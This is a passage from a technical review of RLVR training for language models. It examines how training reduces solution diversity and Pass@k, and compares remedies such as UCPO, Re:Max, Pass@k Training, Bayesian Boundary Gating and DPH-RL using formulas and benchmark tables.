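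Solutions to ordinary mathematics problems can become much less varied without any loss of Pass@k. Zhou and Li compared Qwen2.5-7B with a public RLVR-trained version on six benchmarks, using the share of distinct calculation sequences as a rough measure of variety. That share fell from 78.0% to 44.4%, while Pass@64 rose from 75.4% to 76.0%. For the 14-billion-parameter pair, Pass@64 was 77.4% both before and after training.

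### Why token entropy is a poor guide to diversity

Token entropy averages over correct and wrong responses, so it can change when neither kind becomes more or less varied. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two parts:

$$H = p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here p is the probability of a correct response. If entropy is 0.3 in correct responses and 0.6 in wrong ones, raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers H from 0.48 to 0.36. H falls by a quarter solely because the model makes fewer mistakes.

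Wrong responses tend to have higher entropy. Yu and Li's group trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR methods, and wrong responses had higher average token entropy in all 12 models. The difference could arise because models fail more often on harder problems, so the researchers also compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the confidence intervals excluded equal entropy in 10.

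Yu and colleagues also sorted correct responses by solution strategy, using an automatic classification that they audited against human judgements. The trained models for which they report results kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number of strategies. Low entropy did not determine how much of this diversity remained. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy but kept 96.0%, whereas GTPO, whose entropy was also near zero, kept 83.7%.

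Methods that kept more modes also tended to have a higher Pass@64 on MATH500, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six methods at the smaller model size and 1.00 across five at the larger. This evidence is exploratory because each method had one training run per size, all the models came from one family, and many of the differences in Pass@64 amount to a few problems. Some methods may also change the model more than others, which could reduce both quantities without one causing the other. Four of the six smaller models had fewer modes than the base model but a slightly higher Pass@64.

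Raising entropy does not reliably raise diversity either. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct response that appear in no other correct response to the same problem. This share averaged 0.182 under GRPO, 0.174 under KL-Cov and 0.154 with an entropy bonus. Yet the entropy bonus gave a slightly higher average Pass@64 than GRPO on all three models. Greater variety among correct solutions, by this measure, does not explain that gain.

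Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, therefore restrict the entropy bonus to correct responses. Their effective entropy is

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

where r(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Adding it to the GRPO objective gives correct responses an extra push that is stronger for less probable ones. Effective entropy is not a pure measure of diversity, because it also depends on the total probability of correct responses.

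To measure diversity separately from entropy, Fu and colleagues took eight correct responses per model on each of 441 MATH500 problems and grouped them by strategy. Their method, VEPO, averaged 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 for GRPO. VEPO also had a higher average Pass@32 than GRPO on six benchmarks, at 71.6% versus 70.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 78.5% versus 77.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus scored slightly below plain GRPO at both sizes. The paper does not report results for the models before training, so it is unclear whether VEPO recovers lost coverage.

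### Rewarding rare solutions and rehearsing old ones

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, acts on the third step of their argument. Instead of giving all n correct rollouts in a group the same advantage, it multiplies A⁺ by n·w_i, where

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

Here q̂_i is the probability of rollout i divided by the combined probability of the n correct rollouts, and τ sets the strength of the correction. With two correct rollouts whose probabilities are in a 3:1 ratio and τ at 0.5, the common one gets 0.75A⁺ and the rare one 1.25A⁺, so the total stays the same. Because q̂_i depends on the probability of the full text, an unusual wording of a familiar solution is also reinforced more strongly.

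The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The share of unique equations also rose, from 0.182 to 0.215. The largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark was 13.3 points, or four problems, on AIME24 with Qwen2.5-7B. As with VEPO, the comparison does not include the models before RLVR.

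UCPO can only strengthen solutions that appear in the current group. Re:Max, the method of d'Aliberti and colleagues, also preserves solutions that have stopped appearing. It stores one correct response for each mode the model discovers on a training problem, up to 16 modes, and keeps training on the stored responses with equal weight. This replay was tested on ModeBench by adding it to MaxRL, which gives correct rollouts more weight when they are rare. It raised Pass@8 by 15.4 points and PCMD by 0.088 for Qwen2.5-3B, and by 30.7 points and 0.300 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

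Replay does not always restore the original variety. On the ingredient task, the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model had a PCMD of 0.91. Dr. GRPO reduced it to about zero, and Dr. GRPO with replay (Re:Dr) ended at about 0.5.

The gain in Pass@8 also seems to come mainly from replaying successes, not from balancing modes. Replaying each mode in proportion to how often the model produced it, instead of weighting modes equally, led to 0.32 fewer extra modes per problem in eight samples, but average Pass@8 was only one point lower, well within the uncertainty.

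Standard mathematics benchmarks separate the two effects more clearly. They check only the final answer, so Re:Dr can store just one response per problem and cannot balance different derivations. It still recovered most of the Pass@32 that Dr. GRPO had lost. On AMC23, Pass@32 was 87.5% for the base model, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% with Re:Dr's replay. On OlympiadBench, it was 62.8%, 54.6% and 62.0%. On the other four benchmarks, Re:Dr finished above the base model. MaxRL without replay also reached 85.0% on AMC23, so giving more weight to rare successes can bring Pass@32 close to the base model's level without explicitly protecting diversity.

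### Narrowing without reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions, can also lower Pass@k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that Pass@1 improved during this training while Pass@k deteriorated. Averaging the final weights with those of an early checkpoint recovered almost all of the lost Pass@k. Supervised fine-tuning uses neither rewards nor the model's own samples, so the feedback between sampling and reinforcement cannot be the only cause of falling Pass@k.

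Diversity also depends on how many solutions the training data include for each problem. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown solutions from their solver. With one solution per training problem, the model found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new problems. With eight, it found 76.6%. The final GRPO checkpoint found 26.8%.

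## Coverage: training for Pass@k and whether it recovers lost problems

Methods that control entropy or diversity can raise Pass@k only indirectly, through p. A more direct remedy is to make Pass@k the training objective. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) transforms the rewards of a batch so that training favours sets of samples whose best member scores well. Pass@k Training (Chen, Qin and colleagues) instead changes how GRPO computes advantages.

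### Rewarding groups of attempts

In its simplest form, Pass@k Training divides the rollouts for a problem into groups of k. A group receives a reward of 1 if it contains at least one correct response and 0 otherwise. The algorithm computes advantages from these rewards as GRPO does and assigns each response its group's advantage. A wrong response therefore gets a positive advantage if it shares a group with a correct one.

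To remove this element of luck, Chen, Qin and colleagues average over every possible group of k. With N rollouts, of which W are wrong, the average group reward and its standard deviation are

$$\bar R = 1-\frac{\binom{W}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$$

and the advantages of correct and wrong responses are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\bar R-\frac{\binom{W-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}\right)$$

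If one of eight rollouts is correct and k is 4, half of the 70 possible groups of four contain it, so those groups have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The correct rollout appears only in successful groups, so it gets +1. Each wrong rollout appears in 35 groups, of which 15 succeed and 20 fail, so its average advantage is −5/35, or about −0.143.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Pass@4 training: correct | Pass@4 training: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
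|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.143 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.17 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 |

In Pass@4 training with eight rollouts per problem, a problem drops out of the update once five or more rollouts are correct, because every group of four then contains a success. GRPO keeps training on the problem until all eight are correct. The sum of the rollouts' absolute advantages peaks at two correct rollouts under Pass@4 training and at four under GRPO, so Pass@k Training devotes a larger share of the update to hard problems.

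Rewarding some wrong responses is not enough to produce the benefit. When Chen, Qin and colleagues flipped the rewards of a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses, both Pass@1 and Pass@k fell, and they fell further at the higher rates.

### Results against the starting model

The main test used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of logic puzzle. The researchers drew eight samples per puzzle, so k is at most 8, and they refer to Pass@8 in a later experiment on the same benchmark. The values below are percentages.

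| Training | Pass@1, 7B | Pass@8, 7B | Pass@1, 32B | Pass@8, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k Training | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k Training, then ordinary RLVR | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, Pass@k Training beat ordinary RLVR on both measures, and using the two in sequence did better than either alone. Much of that further gain came from cryptographic puzzles, where Pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary RLVR alone, and its overall scores differed little between methods. Using the two in sequence adds a second stage of training, which may account for part of its lead.

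These results hardly test recovery, because ordinary RLVR had already doubled Pass@8. The same researchers' experiments with instruction-tuned Llama models are better tests, because ordinary RLVR sometimes lowered Pass@k below its starting level. The table lists these cases, except arithmetic puzzles, where every score was below 3%.

| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Pass@k Training | Pass@k Training, then ordinary RLVR |
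|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, logic puzzles | 44.3 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| 8B, logic puzzles | 41.7 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| 8B, search puzzles | 17.0 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| 3B, OlymMATH easy | 14.4 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| 3B, OlymMATH hard | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 8B, OlymMATH easy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 8B, OlymMATH hard | 7.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Pass@k Training alone restored the starting level in two of the seven cases, recovered part of the loss in four, and made no difference in one. The puzzle scores are again Pass@8. Chen, Qin and colleagues do not state k for OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, but it must be larger than 8. Pass@8 can be at most eight times Pass@1, and in the same set of results the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% at Pass@1 and 4.3% at Pass@k on AIME 2025.

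### What the objective rewards

Differentiating the formula for Pass@k with respect to the model's parameters θ shows how the objective differs from accuracy:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{Pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}k(1-p_x)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p_x$$

Here N is the number of problems. The gradient of accuracy is the same sum without the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1), so training for Pass@k is equivalent to training for accuracy with each problem weighted by that factor. With k = 8, the weight is 0.06 for a problem the model solves half the time, 3.8 for one it solves 10% of the time, and 7.5 for one it solves 1% of the time.

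This formula doesn't reward different solutions to the same problem, since p counts all correct responses alike. But it does reward a model for varying its answers when it is unsure which is right. Suppose a model cannot tell two types of problem apart, and the right answer is A for one type and B for the other. If it always answers A, both Pass@1 and Pass@8 are 50%. If it picks A or B at random, Pass@1 is still 50%, but Pass@8 is 99.6%. Consistent with this, Chen, Qin and colleagues found that wrong answers on maze problems became more varied under Pass@k Training but not under ordinary RLVR. On puzzles, token entropy also stayed higher under Pass@k Training and began to rise after step 200.

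Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, derives the same gradient and argues that Pass@k is a useful diagnostic of exploration but a poor objective. The weight is largest when p is close to zero, but training must estimate the gradient of p from the model's own rollouts. If none is correct, there is no correct answer to reinforce. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout. When p is close to 1, the weight approaches zero. For any single problem, the Pass@k gradient also points in the same direction as the accuracy gradient, so Yu recommends methods that encourage exploration explicitly.

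Pass@k Training has difficulty with problems whose success rates are near zero, but so does GRPO. This limits what Pass@k Training can recover, but doesn't make it worse than GRPO. The vanishing weight on problems with success rates near 1 is a drawback for accuracy but harmless for coverage, because the model already solves those problems.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, reply that the Pass@1 and Pass@k gradients point in the same direction on each problem, but their averages over many problems can conflict. Because all problems share the model's parameters, an update that raises p on a hard problem may lower it on easy ones, and Pass@k gives the hard problem more weight. In five training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with Pass@8 as the objective, Pass@8 on MATH-500 rose from 83.80% to 85.45%, while Pass@1 fell from 70.07% to 67.67%.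 The two gradients were almost perpendicular at first (cosine 0.03) and partly opposed by the end (cosine −0.25).

Training for Pass@k therefore differs from training for accuracy by more than step size. Here it raised Pass@8 above the starting model's but lowered accuracy, whereas RLVR usually raises accuracy and lowers Pass@k. Chen, Qin and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy relative to their starting models, but those models had much more accuracy left to gain.

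### Overtraining on solved problems

The same weights underlie a rival account of why Pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame updates on problems that the model can already solve, rather than low entropy or the loss of particular solutions. If one rollout in eight is correct, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which gives a Pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can improve accuracy but cannot meaningfully raise Pass@256. They call such updates overtraining and argue that most updates in RLVR are overtraining.

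They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) over about 7,500 problems from MATH. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' checkpoints showed a similar pattern, with most of the decline coming late in training.

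The estimate of 1/8 is rough. A problem with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in eight rollouts about 4% of the time, and its Pass@256 is only 72%, so it has room to improve. A problem with p = 0.05 produces no success in 66% of groups, even though its Pass@256 is practically 100%. More importantly, saturation explains why an update doesn't raise Pass@256, but not why Pass@256 would fall. That requires training on solved problems to lower p on others, for example through the interference that Barakat and colleagues describe.

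To test for harm, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems with the same number of correct rollouts out of eight (zero, one, four or eight). Training on problems with zero successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes could lower Pass@256, and the declines tended to grow with the number of successes. The model could learn from groups with no successes because this experiment gave every wrong response a reward of −1, which shifts probability towards responses the model has not just tried.

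This supports their account but leaves another explanation open. Groups with zero successes contain only negative updates, and groups with eight contain only positive ones. Negative updates tend to raise entropy and positive ones tend to lower it, so the result could be due to the direction of the updates rather than the difficulty of the problems. One way to separate the two would be to train only on the wrong responses to easy problems.

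### Problems gained and lost

Pass@256 can fall overall even when a model solves new problems, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked 976 individual problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, drawing 256 samples per problem from each checkpoint. The base model solved 711 of them at least once. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the other 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of those 265 and no longer solved 152 of the original 711, a net loss of 114.

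Some of these changes are noise, since a problem with a tiny p can be solved once in one set of samples and never in the next. But if p had not changed on any problem, gains and losses would be about equally common. A split of 38 to 152 is far too uneven for that, so the loss is real. The evidence for gains is weaker, because 21 of the 38 newly solved problems had a single correct response and only three had five or more. If p is unchanged and two equal sets of samples contain five successes in total, all five fall in the later set about 3% of the time. Even for the clearer gains, we know only that the base model failed 256 times, not that it could never solve these problems.

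### Spending updates on unsolved problems

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the remedy that Chen, Zheng and colleagues propose, selects problems, whereas Clip-Cov and KL-Cov select tokens. It uses the weight from the Pass@k gradient but allows for uncertainty about p. Before sampling, it treats every value of p as equally likely. After m successes in n rollouts, p follows a Beta distribution, and the expected weight is

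$$u(m)=\frac{k\,(n+1)!\,(n-m+k-1)!}{(n-m)!\,(n+k)!}$$

In training, the researchers set k to 16 and n to 8. A problem then has a weight of 6.0 with no successes, 2.1 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. The method skips problems with four or more. It also reduces the weight of correct responses to 0.3, a technique from earlier work labeled "reduced reward" in the table. Each table cell shows Pass@1 and Pass@256 as percentages.

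| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Reduced reward, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Reduced reward, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Reduced reward, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
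| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG matched or exceeded the base model's Pass@256 on all four benchmarks while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. With full rewards for correct responses, Pass@256 was 68.7% on OlympiadBench and 72.4% on Minerva. Reducing those rewards therefore recovered at least half of the loss before BBG selected any problems. Simply stopping after five epochs brought Pass@256 to within 1.5 points of the base model's on every benchmark.

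The result is better described as recovery than as expansion, because BBG leads the base model by only two problems on MATH-500, about one on Minerva and three on AIME 2025. BBG was also less accurate than GRPO, by 1.9 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. They ran each method only once, so they could not measure variation between runs. Their scoring accepts a response if any boxed expression matches the answer, so it may credit a response that offers several answers.

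In maze experiments by Chen, Qin and colleagues, skipping easy problems by setting their advantages to zero improved training rewards and test scores, but only delayed the point at which performance levelled off. Reducing the advantages gradually as accuracy rose worked better.

### Keeping the starting model's solutions

Instead of skipping easy problems, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use them to keep the model close to its starting point. Many RLVR algorithms include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The researchers replace it with the forward version, among others:

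$$D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},\qquad D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here π is the current model and π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training gradually eliminates the second. The reverse penalty never exceeds 0.105, even when the second response has disappeared. The forward penalty is 0.37 when that response's probability reaches 0.001 and 0.60 at 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

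Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), samples the starting model several times on every training problem before RLVR begins. Problems it solves almost every time go into one set, and the rest go into a second. On the second set, the model trains for reward with no divergence penalty. On the first, it trains only to stay close to the starting model, using one stored correct response per problem. With the forward divergence, this keeps the stored responses probable, much like the replay of old successes in Re:Max. A variant uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically.

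This protects the problems that need it least, because Pass@k at large k depends on problems the model rarely solves, and the penalty doesn't apply to those. They can benefit only indirectly, either because rehearsal limits how far the shared parameters move or because the method, like BBG, stops rewarding success on easy problems.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested DPH-RL on mathematics and on writing database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with the reverse penalty or no penalty had lower Pass@k than the base model and solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. DPH-RL beat GRPO on both Pass@1 and Pass@k. The researchers claim only that it reduces the decline in Pass@k from the base model, whereas BBG fully recovered Pass@k on its four benchmarks.
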